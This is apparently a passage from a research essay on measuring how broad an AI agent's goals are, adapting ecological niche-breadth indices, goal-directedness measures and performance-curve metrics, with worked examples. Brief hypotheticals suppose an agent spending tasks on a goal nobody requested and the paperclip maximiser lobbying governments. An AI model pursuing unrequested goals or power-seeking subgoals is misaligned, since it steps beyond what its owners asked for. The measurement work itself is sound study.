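Johnson's remedy was to rank the foods by use and by availability and compare the ranks. In his example, z ranks above y whether or not x is on the list. But the method gives only an order of preference, so it can't measure breadth.

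Corrected scores can also change even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. *Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use*, a study of sage-grouse after a huge wildfire, explains that a ratio of use to availability can shift merely because the landscape has changed. If translations grow from 1% to 21% of Agent A's requests while software falls to 50%, and its owner keeps its work the same, its B′ falls from 1 to 0.79. The fall is real in that Agent A now turns down translations that people want, but someone who saw only the index might think the agent had changed its habits.

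*The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use–availability designs* (2010) states the general rule that measured preference depends on both the sample of use and the sample of availability. In *Practical guidance on characterizing availability in resource selection functions*, Northrup, Hooten and colleagues (2013) advise researchers to test how sensitive their results are to the availability sample. This is easy to do for an agent, since anyone who has the log can recompute the index with several different sets of available options.

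The shares of use and availability must also be in the same unit. If translations are 1% of Agent A's requests but take up a quarter of its working hours, an analyst who measured use in hours and availability in requests would get a B′ of 0.15 even if the agent accepted every request.

### A goal that nobody offered

Suppose Agent A starts to devote 10% of its tasks to compiling a history of the office's recurring software faults. Nobody requested this, and it wasn't on any list. The agent divides the other 90% of its work in the same proportions as before.

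Levins' index rises from 1.91 to 2.30, as expected when an agent takes up a new kind of goal. PS falls from 1 to 0.90 and FT from 1 to 0.95, because the new goal has a use share of 0.10 and an availability share of zero. Inventing a goal therefore makes the agent score as narrower on both indices. B′ is undefined because its formula now requires dividing 0.01 by zero.

Zeros also cause problems in ecology. In *Refining Niche Metric Calculations*, Özkan, Özdemir and colleagues (2026) discuss a related method that weights resource states by how distinct they are. They note that an empty resource state can make the weights zero or undefined, so ecologists need an ad hoc correction. *Home-range use patterns and movements of the Siberian flying squirrel* contains two such corrections. The researchers replaced the zero with 0.01 when a squirrel never used a habitat, and filled in the other squirrels'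 average ratio of use to availability when its home range did not contain the habitat.

Neither correction works for B′ here. No other agent was offered the invented goal, so there is no average to use. Inserting a small availability share gives a value for B′, but that value depends almost entirely on the share chosen. A share of 0.01 gives a B′ of 0.55, a share of 0.001 gives 0.09, and a share of 0.0001 gives 0.01.

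Animals can't eat food that isn't there, so if a stomach contains a beetle that the survey missed, the survey was incomplete, and a small positive number is a reasonable estimate of the beetle's availability. The fault history's true availability, however, is zero. The nearest ecological parallel is what Devictor and colleagues call niche construction, in which organisms modify their own niche, as beavers do when they dam a stream. An ecologist can add the pond to the map once it exists, but an analyst who did the same with the agent's goal would have to base its availability on the agent's own activity. Use would then match availability by definition, and the score would stay at 1 whatever the agent invented.

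It is better to leave invented goals, such as the fault history, out of the corrected index and separately report the percentage of tasks that served them, which an owner would want to know anyway. One could argue that the fault history was available all along because the agent's tools allowed it, but those tools also allow countless other projects, and there is no sensible way to give each of them a share. For Agent A, the report would show that 10% of its tasks served goals nobody had offered and that its B′ for the rest was 1.

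### Offering every goal equally

Experiments can remove much of the difficulty by making opportunities equal. Arnillas and Carscadden, in *When indices disagree*, counted more than 50 indices of niche breadth and found that they can give uncorrelated results. They point out that an index need not include prey abundance if the experimenter has already made it equal, but should include it for an animal in natural conditions.

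Ecologists call such an experiment a cafeteria trial. They offer an animal several foods in equal amounts and record what it takes. In one experiment with a predatory fish, the tank always held four prey of each of three colours, and the experimenters replaced each victim at once. The fish ate 105 of the first colour, 67 of the second and 28 of the third. A common way to express the result is Manly's preference index, which divides each food's p/a by the sum of these ratios over all foods:

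α = (p/a) / Σ(p/a)

The fish's values are 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. With three foods, an animal without preferences would score 0.33 for each. The values add up to 1, so they can go into Levins' index, which gives the fish's preferences a breadth of about 2.5 out of 3. The no-preference value depends on the number of foods, so results from trials with different numbers of foods are not comparable.

Manly's index also works on field data, so we could correct for availability mathematically instead of running the trial. *Relative Selection Strength* does something similar for elk. It uses Johnson's definition of preference as use when an animal encounters all types of resource with equal probability, and calculates how elk would select places at different distances from roads if every distance were equally available.

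This calculation assumes that the animal's relative preferences would stay the same under the new supply, which may not be true of Agent B. Agent B's ratios of use to availability run from 0.29 for software to 20 for translation, so Manly's index is 0.70 for translation and 0.01 for software. The calculation therefore predicts that Agent B would choose translation seven times out of ten if all five goals were equally available. But Agent B may be following a rule to give each goal a fifth of its time, in which case it would choose translation two times out of ten. Only a trial could show which prediction is right.

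In a trial for an agent, the tester might offer five tasks at a time, one from each category, of similar length and importance. The agent picks one, a new task from the same category replaces it, and the agent chooses again, a few hundred times in all. The tester would shuffle the order and vary the wording, in case the agent tends to take whatever comes first or sounds most urgent. Tasks are easier to replace than prey, because the tester can prepare as many as needed.

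Many real agents instead work through a fixed backlog, and if they finish it, the totals don't reveal their preferences. Rodgers's index, from the 1980s, handles this case by measuring when an animal eats each food as well as how much. It plots the proportion eaten against time, measures the area under each curve, and divides by the largest area. Snowshoe hares in one 48-hour trial ate all of the bog birch, 85% of the willow and 20% of the spruce. Because they ate the birch sooner, willow scores only 0.71 against 1 for birch, and spruce scores 0.14. The index would likewise detect a preference in an agent that finishes every task but always leaves the spreadsheets until last.

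A trial that offers every category equally still covers only the categories the tester thought of, so the fault history could not appear in it unless the menu included an option to do something else. The agent's instructions may also decide the outcome. An assistant whose owner has told it to put software first will pick software in the trial too, and the result will reflect that instruction. Arnillas and Carscadden warn more generally that experiments cover few conditions and can exclude processes that matter outside the laboratory. For an office assistant, these include deadlines, impatient users and tasks that arrive in bursts.

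An agent's choices also don't show what it can do well. It might choose translation every time and translate badly, or never choose travel bookings but handle them perfectly when asked.

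## What counts as one goal, and how finely should goals be divided?

The goals in Agent A's log were already sorted into five categories, and every index described so far depends on that sorting. Whoever sorts them has to decide which stretches of activity count as pursuing a goal, and where one goal ends and the next begins.

### When does behaviour show a goal?

A log entry such as "spreadsheet, 40 minutes" shows that an agent spent time on a spreadsheet, but not that it was trying to get the spreadsheet right. Definitions can blur this difference between working on something and pursuing a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes goal-directed behaviour as an ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, but an agent can have that ability without using it.

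*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The paper measures goal-directedness by how much better the predictions are when we assume that the system pursues a given goal than when we assume that it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A model that assumes random movement gives each direction a probability of 0.5, or a log-probability of −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model of an imperfect cheese-seeker predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that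 always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The score is zero for random movement and for any goal that the agent cannot affect.

A second experiment shows that inferring goals from a log by best fit can make them look narrower than they are. An agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal area of one to four squares. As the area grew, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and "reach those particular squares" predicted its path better than its true goal did.

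This measure doesn't separate effort from ability, so a keen but clumsy agent can score as low as an indifferent one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available abilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual − random performance) / (full-ability − random performance)

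The researchers tested eight language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. They used the errors from that test to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it used its full measuring ability. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers averaged 18 cm and the model's actual towers averaged 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 2/3.

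Most of the models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the scores are dated, but the method still works for any task that can be divided into parts.

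The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. This matters for breadth because weighting an agent's tasks by goal-directedness changes its use shares only if its effort varies between categories. For example, if Agent A's spreadsheet tasks had a goal-directedness of zero, removing them would lower its count of goals from 5 to 4 and its Levins' index from 1.91 to 1.76. However, all four tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short.

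Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such measures can be objective. If every path in a grid ends in a black hole, a mouse can reach the hole as well by moving at random as by any other strategy, and whether it counts as seeking the hole depends on how the researcher models the situation. Looking inside the system may not help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, but the classifier did no better than chance.

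Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence from inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal square, and could decode roughly where it was and where the goal was from its internal activity. This was a much easier case because the researchers already knew the goal. But researchers can calculate a breadth index without settling what an agent really wants, as long as they have a rule for sorting the log that two analysts would apply in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

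### Final goals and subgoals

The paperclip maximiser is a standard thought experiment in AI safety about a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do so, it might spend 50% of its time mining ore, 30% writing code and 20% lobbying governments. Its Levins' index is 1 if only final goals count as goals, and 2.63 if each of these three activities counts as one.

The number of goals an ordinary assistant has also depends on how we count them. Agent A may have a single final goal, to do what its users ask. If we count five kinds of task as its goals, its effective number of goals is 1.91, and if we count each of 1,000 requests as a separate goal, the number is 1,000. The paperclip maximiser is broader than Agent A when we count activities, but the two are equal when we count final goals. A breadth figure is therefore meaningful only once the analyst has chosen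 which level of goals to count.

Watching an agent in one environment often doesn't reveal whether it is pursuing a final goal or a subgoal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final goal only through some subgoal, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards the subgoal as towards the final goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser that can affect paperclip production only through its wire supply will look at least as goal-directed towards wire as towards paperclips.

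The remedy is to make the subgoal useless and see whether the agent still pursues it. Arghal and colleagues did this with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked it up 67% of the time. The key was thus mainly a subgoal, but it still attracted the agent somewhat when it had no use. The same test for the paperclip maximiser would be to supply it with unlimited steel and see whether it went on mining.

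For an assistant, the most practical level is the result that someone asked for, since the log usually records it. Opening a file or searching the web as a step towards that result would not count as a separate goal. For an agent that sets its own goals, the list should contain whatever it keeps pursuing even when it no longer serves another goal. The paperclip maximiser then has a breadth of 1. An analyst can report the breadth of its subgoals separately to capture the alarming range of things it would do for paperclips.

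Counting subgoals as goals would also confuse breadth with goal complexity, one of the four properties of agents that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe. Their scale for it has six levels:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal, and so is not an agent |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
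| GC.3 | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| GC.4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves |
| GC.5 | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones |

Goal complexity (GC) describes the structure of subgoals beneath a single goal, so it need not rise with breadth, which is the number of different goals an agent pursues. The Waymo car is narrow but rated GC.4, while the more general ChatGPT-3.5 is rated only GC.3. Counting the car's subgoals as separate goals would make it look broad. Complexity and breadth are linked only at GC.5, because an agent that keeps inventing goals will probably also spread its activity over more kinds of goals.

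### One system under three descriptions

Even at a fixed level, the same work can be described in several ways. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (producing text piece by piece). The system looks very general under the first description and very narrow under the last. Crediting a system with everything it helps bring about, as the broad description does, also has the odd result that encryption software is more general than the language model, because far more services rely on it.

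They prefer to call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. On this view, a company that sells one service is specialised, however much accounting and recruitment it does internally. This definition is consistent with counting only requested results, and it stops the owner from making a system look broader by describing its purpose more grandly.

But it doesn't settle how to count the tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the functions in a system's programming interface, though they acknowledge that some functions are more general than others. A chatbot may have just one function, which takes any text and returns text. By that count it is as specialised as a calculator with only one function. To describe the chatbot's breadth, someone has to divide what people type into kinds of request, and the result depends on how finely they divide it.

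### Splitting one goal into seven

Suppose a new list splits Agent A's "fixing software" into seven categories, one for each programming language it works in, each with a share of 0.10. The sum of squares falls from 0.5242 to 0.1042, so Levins' index rises from 1.91 to 9.60 and the standardised score from 0.23 to 0.86. Agent A's score moves from the specialist end of the scale to near the generalist end, although its behaviour has not changed.

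Using the same list for every agent can still bias comparisons between them. Suppose a second agent spends 70% of its tasks on email and 15% on software, the reverse of Agent A. Both agents have a Levins' index of 1.91 on the old list, but on the new one Agent A scores 9.60 and the second agent scores 1.98. A list written by programmers will tend to make programming agents look broad, because programmers see more distinctions within their own field.

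Ecologists have the same problem with sampling plots. Colwell and Futuyma imagine ten plots between a dry hillside and a stream, and five species of mite that each prefer a different dampness. The species that live where the plots are closest together turn up in more of them, so they seem to have broader niches. Moving the plots closer together at the two ends or in the middle therefore changes which species seem broader, even though the mites' tolerance stays the same.

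### What correcting for availability achieves

The availability-corrected indices B′, FT and PS, which compare an agent's use with its opportunities, withstand this kind of splitting. Take a category with use share p and availability share a, and divide it into parts. Each part gets some fraction w of the use and the same fraction w of the availability, and the fractions add up to 1. The parts then contribute:

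- to the sum in B′: Σ (wp)²/(wa) = Σ w(p²/a) = p²/a
- to FT: Σ √(wp × wa) = Σ w√(pa) = √(pa)
- to PS: Σ min(wp, wa) = Σ w min(p, a) = min(p, a)

In each case the parts together contribute as much as the undivided category did, so the index stays the same. For example, Agent A has a B′ of 0.38 if each of its five original categories holds 20% of the opportunities. Splitting software into seven equal parts, each with 10% of the use and a seventh of software's 20% of the opportunities, still gives 0.38.

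If the proportions differ, the indices fall. Suppose all of Agent A's software work were in Python, while the opportunities were spread evenly over the seven languages. Its B′ would drop to 0.06, its PS from 0.50 to 0.33 and its FT from 0.82 to 0.59. These drops are correct, because the finer list shows a preference that could not be seen in the coarse one. Splitting categories can only lower these three indices or leave them unchanged. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* gives similar advice on lists of foods, explaining that with a suitable index, an ecologist does no harm by distinguishing more resource states than the animal does, but can be misled by missing a distinction that the animal makes.

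The proof assumes that someone has measured availability. If the analyst instead gives each category on the list an equal share, splitting software into seven raises software's share of the opportunities from 1/5 to 7/11, and Agent A's B′ rises from 0.38 to 0.87. A drawback of the invariance is that these indices, which measure selectiveness and not variety, cannot show that Agent A's seven programming languages are more alike than email and travel are.

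### Taking similarity into account

Colwell and Futuyma proposed weighting each resource state by its distinctness, based on how differently other species use it. A plot with an unusual set of inhabitants gets a large weight. In their made-up example, two species each use eight of twelve resource states equally, so both have an unweighted breadth of 0.82. Weighting raises the breadth to 0.93 for the species that uses four highly distinct states and four ordinary ones, and lowers it to 0.49 for the species whose eight states are nearly interchangeable. Colwell and Futuyma called such corrections a "fine adjustment" that could not make up for a poor study design.

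A later method compares the categories in pairs. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold's 2012 formula uses a table Z of similarities, from 0 for categories with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones:

D = (Σ p(Zp)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here Zp is the average similarity between a category and a task drawn at random from the log, and q sets the weight of rare goals, as in the Hill numbers. At q = 2, D is one divided by the expected similarity of two randomly chosen items (Leinster and Meckes, 2015, *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*). In that case, D equals Levins' index if different categories always have a similarity of 0.

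Suppose 40% of an agent's tasks involve Python bugs, 40% involve JavaScript bugs and 20% involve travel. The two kinds of bug have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to travel. If similarity is ignored, the sum of the squared shares is 0.36 and Levins' index is 2.78. Including the similarity between the bugs adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.288, to the sum. D, the index that accounts for similarity, is then 1/0.648, or 1.54, close to the 1.47 obtained by merging the two kinds of bug into one goal.

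The same correction removes most of the increase caused by splitting Agent A's software work into seven languages. If the languages have a pairwise similarity of 0.9, Agent A's effective number of goals is 2.07, not 9.60. If their similarity is 1, the number returns to exactly 1.91, its value before the split.

Taking similarity into account can only lower the effective number or leave it unchanged. (*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, which applied the formula in 2026 to the places that image generators depict, has this the wrong way round when it describes the Hill number as always the smaller.)

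It also changes which agent counts as broadest. Leinster and Meckes point out that a pond with two similar frog species and one newt species is not at its most diverse when each makes up a third of the animals, because two-thirds would then be frogs. For the three goals above, the broadest agent would spend 26% of its tasks on each kind of bug and 49% on travel, which gives 2.05 effective goals. Leinster and Meckes prove that this maximum is the same for every q. It is a better basis for standardising breadth than the number of categories, since adding near-duplicates to the list hardly raises it.

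The Vendi score, from machine learning, does not require categories. The analyst takes n tasks from the log, fills a table with the similarity of every pair, divides the table by n and calculates its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to 1, like use shares, and each measures how much of the variation lies along one independent direction. *VendiRL* (2025) defines the score as e to the power of the Shannon index of these eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the tasks are identical and n if they have nothing in common. *VendiRL* applies it to the skills that an agent learns without outside rewards. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to other values of q, including the one that corresponds to Levins' index.

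The table shows the agent with two kinds of bug under each method.

| Effective number of goals | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated goals | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| Vendi score, similarity 0.9 | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| Leinster and Cobbold, similarity 0.9 | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Both kinds of bug merged | 1.65 | 1.47 |

The two methods disagree because goals with a similarity of 0.9 count as more different under the Vendi score than under the Leinster–Cobbold number. At q = 2, for instance, the Vendi score uses the average squared similarity, and 0.9 squared is 0.81. Comparing one agent's Vendi score with another's Leinster–Cobbold number would therefore be a mistake.

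### Who decides how similar two goals are?

These methods replace an arbitrary list with a table of similarities, which can be just as arbitrary. If the seven programming languages had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.9, Agent A's effective number of goals would be 3.18 instead of 2.07.

Biologists can measure the similarity of two species by comparing their DNA or counting the years since their lineages separated. Leinster and Meckes also mention a crude alternative based on classification, such as 0.8 for two species in the same genus and 0.5 for two in the same family. Goals have no DNA or agreed family tree. People could rate the similarity of each pair of goals, but a list of 100 categories has 4,950 pairs. Their ratings may also be too inconsistent to calculate a Vendi score, which uses the logarithms of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues. If goals A and C each have a similarity of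 0.9 to B but 0 to each other, one eigenvalue is negative and has no real logarithm. Leinster and Cobbold's formula still works in that case.

An analyst could adapt Colwell and Futuyma's approach to judge how similar goals are with less reliance on opinion. Given logs from many agents, two goals would count as similar if the same agents tend to pursue both. This would work best for agents that differ in tools and training. Among general assistants that do whatever people ask, the pattern would mostly reflect which requests users tend to make together.

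The quickest option is an embedding model, which turns each task's description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can compare thousands of tasks in minutes, but because it compares only their descriptions, rewording a task can change the agent's measured breadth. It may also give similar lists to "delete the old backups" and "restore the old backups", since they share a subject and most of their words, although an owner would consider them opposites.

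Measured breadth also depends on how similarities are scaled. If a model gave even unrelated tasks a similarity of 0.3, the average similarity could never fall below 0.3, and no agent could have more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, effective goals by Leinster and Cobbold's formula. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes a common way to turn distances into similarities, e^(−u × distance), where u is a scaling factor. At u = 0, all goals count as identical and every agent has a breadth of 1. As u grows, breadth approaches the ordinary Hill number. An evaluator who is free to choose u can therefore get any breadth between 1 and the Hill number.

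Two goals may also be similar in one way but not another, whether in the skills they need, the tools they use or the risks they carry. *The Vendi Score* (2022) shows that averaging two similarity functions can give a higher score than the average of their separate scores, if the functions capture different kinds of variation. An auditor worried about harm and an owner interested in skills could reasonably use different similarity tables for the same log.

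Splitting goals does the most damage when it separates near-duplicates, such as the same bug fix in seven languages, and an embedding model is probably good enough to catch these. It could also help an analyst decide when to stop dividing. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) describes a procedure that measures the diversity inside each group and splits the most diverse one next. An analyst applying it to goals could leave "fixing software" whole if its tasks were nearly all alike.

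For less similar goals, such as email and travel, the analyst should check the model's similarity scores against human ratings of a sample of pairs. The analyst should also choose u before seeing the results, publish the table of similarities and repeat the calculation with a second embedding model. If two agents swap ranks when the model changes, their order depends on the choice of embedding model and not on what the agents did.

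## Can breadth be read from performance instead of from choices?

An animal's choices may not show what it can do, so ecologists who want to know its abilities measure how well it performs under different conditions. For example, they bring a lizard to several body temperatures and time its sprint at each. A plot of its speed against temperature is a performance curve, and the width of the curve is another measure of niche breadth. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a set of test scores. A width calculated from them would describe what the agent can achieve, regardless of what its users request.

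Carscadden and colleagues separate a species' niche optimum, the conditions in which it does best, from its niche position, the average of the conditions it occupies. The two differ when the best conditions are rare. Agent A's position is mostly in software, but its optimum could be translation, which it rarely does.

### How wide is a curve?

*Performance in a variable world* describes a typical temperature curve as rising from a critical minimum, below which performance is unacceptably low, to a peak at the optimum temperature. The curve then falls to a critical maximum, often much more steeply than it rose. Gabriel and Lynch (1992), in *The selective advantage of reaction norms for environmental tolerance*, summarised such a curve by its optimum and its width.

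Biologists measure the width in several ways, including the distance between the two critical limits and performance breadth, the range over which performance stays above a set fraction of the peak, often 80%. These measures can give very different results. In *Running performance with emphasis on low temperatures in a Patagonian lizard*, one population tolerated body temperatures from 1.5 to 42.1 °C, a range of 41 degrees. In 15 cm sprints, the lizards reached 80% of their top speed over a range of only 11 degrees, and 95% over 5 degrees. The 80% range widened to 13.5 degrees in runs of about a metre.

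Measured breadth also depends on the kind of performance tested. *How development and survival combine to determine the thermal sensitivity of insects* reports that temperate species seem to have a wider favourable temperature range than tropical ones when researchers look only at survival or only at speed of development. When the researchers combined the two, species had a breadth of about 12 °C regardless of latitude. An agent's breadth could likewise depend on whether the tester scores accuracy, speed or both.

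### Does width cost height?

Levins asked why every species isn't a generalist when environments vary everywhere. *The problem of mediocre generalists* explains that his models assumed a trade-off in which doing better in one environment means doing worse in another. In a 1987 model, Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel gave every tolerance curve the same area, so a curve twice as wide was half as high. If the same rule held for agents, a very high score in one domain would be a sign of narrowness.

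Huey and Hertz (1984), in *Is a Jack-of-All-Temperatures a Master of None?*, called the assumption "appealing, but largely intuitive". The evidence since then is mixed. Logan and Cox (2020), in *Genetic Constraints, Transcriptome Plasticity, and the Evolutionary Response to Climate Change*, reviewed 15 studies of genetic constraints on temperature curves and reported that 87% found a trade-off between breadth and peak. They also reported that the area under the curve tends to stay constant as its shape changes. *Coping with Temperature at the Warm Edge* gives some further support from the single-celled organism *Paramecium caudatum*.

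Comparisons between species give a different result. Nati, Lindström and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a trade-off between peak performance and performance breadth across temperatures*, compared 28 species of fish by aerobic scope, the capacity to supply oxygen beyond what the body needs at rest. They found no relationship between peak performance and breadth. They considered the 80% cutoff somewhat arbitrary, so they repeated the analysis at 60%, 70% and 90% and got the same result. They suggest that features such as larger gills and a stronger heart raise performance both at the optimum and at other temperatures.

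Some microbial generalists outperform specialists. In the experiment in *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity*, generalist bacteria were often the best performers in each environment, although the way the researchers isolated the strains may have contributed. *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies* reports that generalist microbes tend to dominate specialists locally.

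A study can miss a trade-off by testing too few conditions. *The Genetic Basis of Thermal Reaction Norm Evolution*, a study of viruses that infect bacteria, found one when it covered most of the temperatures at which the viruses can live. If the researchers had measured only between 37 and 44 °C, they would have concluded that trade-offs played no part. Overall, the trade-off seems common within species but is not a general law, so it can't replace measurements of breadth.

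### Ten domains, two agents

A performance curve has a width because temperatures have an order. Domains such as law, chess and translation have no order, so the closest equivalent to width is the number of domains in which an agent performs well enough. Suppose a tester gives two agents tasks in ten domains and records the fraction of tasks each agent completes in each domain. Agent X scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Agent Y scores 0.30 in one domain, 0.26 in eight and 0.10 in the last.

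| Measure of breadth | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Domains at 60% of the agent's peak or better | 5 | 9 |
| Domains at 80% of the agent's peak or better | 3 | 9 |
| Domains at 90% of the agent's peak or better | 2 | 1 |
| Levins' index of the normalised scores | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Domains with a score of at least 0.25 | 7 | 9 |
| Domains with a score of at least 0.50 | 5 | 0 |

By the usual 80% rule, Agent Y is three times as broad as Agent X, although it fails at least 70% of its tasks in every domain. Agent Y's peak score is 0.30, so a domain counts if it scores at least 80% of that, or 0.24. Agent X has to reach 0.76, so its score of 0.70 doesn't count.

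Under the 80% rule, an agent's measured breadth can also fall when the agent improves. If Agent Y's best score rose from 0.30 to 0.33, the threshold would rise to 0.264, and the eight domains where it scores 0.26 would no longer count. Its breadth would fall from 9 to 1, even though it had not become worse in any domain.

Levins' index is steadier, but it doesn't measure the level of performance either. To apply it, we divide each score by the agent's total, which is 5.00 for Agent X and 2.48 for Agent Y, and treat the results as use shares. This division removes all information about how good the agent is, so an agent that completes 1% of the tasks in every domain gets the maximum of 10, as does one that completes them all. Every evenness index has this flaw when applied to scores.

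The flaw does less harm in biology. A species must perform well enough somewhere to survive, so the peak of its performance curve is at least adequate. An agent can stay in operation even if it is bad at everything, so its peak may be low.

The remedy is to count only the domains in which an agent's performance reaches a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, Agent X covers five domains and Agent Y covers none, as one would expect. An analyst who also wants to know how even the abilities are can calculate Levins' index over only the domains that reach the threshold, which gives 4.9 for Agent X.

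The bar still has to be justified by something other than the scores, because Agent Y is broader again when the bar is 0.25. Averaging over all bars from 0 to 1 doesn't avoid the choice, because the average number of domains covered is the sum of the scores, 5.00 for Agent X and 2.48 for Agent Y. That sum measures total performance, so an agent with perfect scores in five domains and zeros in the other five would equal Agent X. A better basis for the bar is the error rate that users can tolerate, which is much lower for paying invoices than for suggesting headlines.

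### Goertzel's intellectual breadth

AI researchers have also proposed an entropy of performance. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) introduced a "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) restated the idea as "intellectual breadth".

The calculation starts with a list of contexts, each a combination of an environment, a goal and a length of time. For each context, the analyst estimates how much of the goal the agent achieves per unit of computing resources and multiplies the result by a weight. The weight expresses how much the environment and the goal count, according to probability distributions chosen in advance. Dividing each product by the total gives a set of shares (s):

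s = (weight × achievement per unit of resources) / total

Intellectual breadth is the entropy (Shannon's index) of these shares.

If the ten domains are the contexts and all have the same weight and resource use, the entropy is 2.07 for Agent X and 2.28 for Agent Y, equivalent to 7.9 and 9.7 effective contexts. Agent Y again looks broader. Goertzel might not object, because he presents breadth as largely independent of capability and measures capability separately. But the breadth figure alone then cannot distinguish general AI from a system that performs uniformly poorly.

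Including resources can also make an agent look narrower when it has only become more efficient. Suppose Agent X needed only a tenth of the resources in its best domain and its scores stayed the same. That domain would then account for 70% of its total, and its effective number of contexts would fall from 7.9 to 3.3.

Goertzel's weights do the opposite of ecology's correction for availability. Ecologists divide use by availability because a record of use already reflects how often each opportunity arose. Goertzel starts from ability, which does not reflect this, and multiplies it by the weight. If the weights are the frequencies of the contexts, the result describes how the agent's successes would be spread in a world with those frequencies, which is closer to a forecast of realised breadth than to a measure of ability.

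Suppose two contexts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that achieves 0.9 in both has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, or 1.4 effective contexts. Another agent achieves 0.1 in the common context and 0.9 in the rare one. Its weight times its performance is 0.09 in each context, so it gets the maximum of 2 effective contexts, even though it is worse in one context and better in neither. As with any Shannon index, splitting a context in two also raises the result, even if each half gets half the weight.

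### Success plotted against difficulty

Unlike domains, task difficulty can be put in order. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used this in 2021 to define a metric of generality that needs no list of domains. They plot the proportion of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the agent's capability. The spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, in which the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

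spread = √(capability × (2 × mean difficulty − capability))

Here the mean difficulty is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, with every difficulty level counted equally. Generality is one divided by the spread, and a normalised version runs from −1 to +1. The table applies these definitions to three agents with equal capability on difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised |
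|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The first agent's successes have a mean difficulty of 2.5. Twice that is 5, the same as its capability, so its spread is zero. The metric is based on the idea that an agent with limited resources is fully general if it can do every task up to a certain difficulty. Such an agent is also predictable, because you can tell from a task's difficulty whether the agent will solve it.

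Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to humans, other animals and AI systems. In a maze test, 496 people had an average normalised generality of 0.31, and 13% of them scored below zero, meaning they did relatively worse on the easy mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). On letter-series puzzles, two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most humans. They solved some hard series with those patterns but failed easy series of other types. In an object-recognition test, humans were more general than macaques and six artificial neural networks.

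The researchers also tested whether generality declines as capability rises. They found a clear decline only among programs that classify iris flowers, and only under one of two definitions of difficulty. All the AI systems in these experiments are old, so the results are weak evidence about modern agents.

The flower classifiers also show why this metric does not measure the range of goals. Each of the 419 programs could only sort irises into three species, yet their average normalised generality was 0.75, much higher than the average for people in the maze test. They were general over difficulties within one narrow task. Similarly, a chess program that solved every chess problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it would get a perfect score on a test made only of chess problems.

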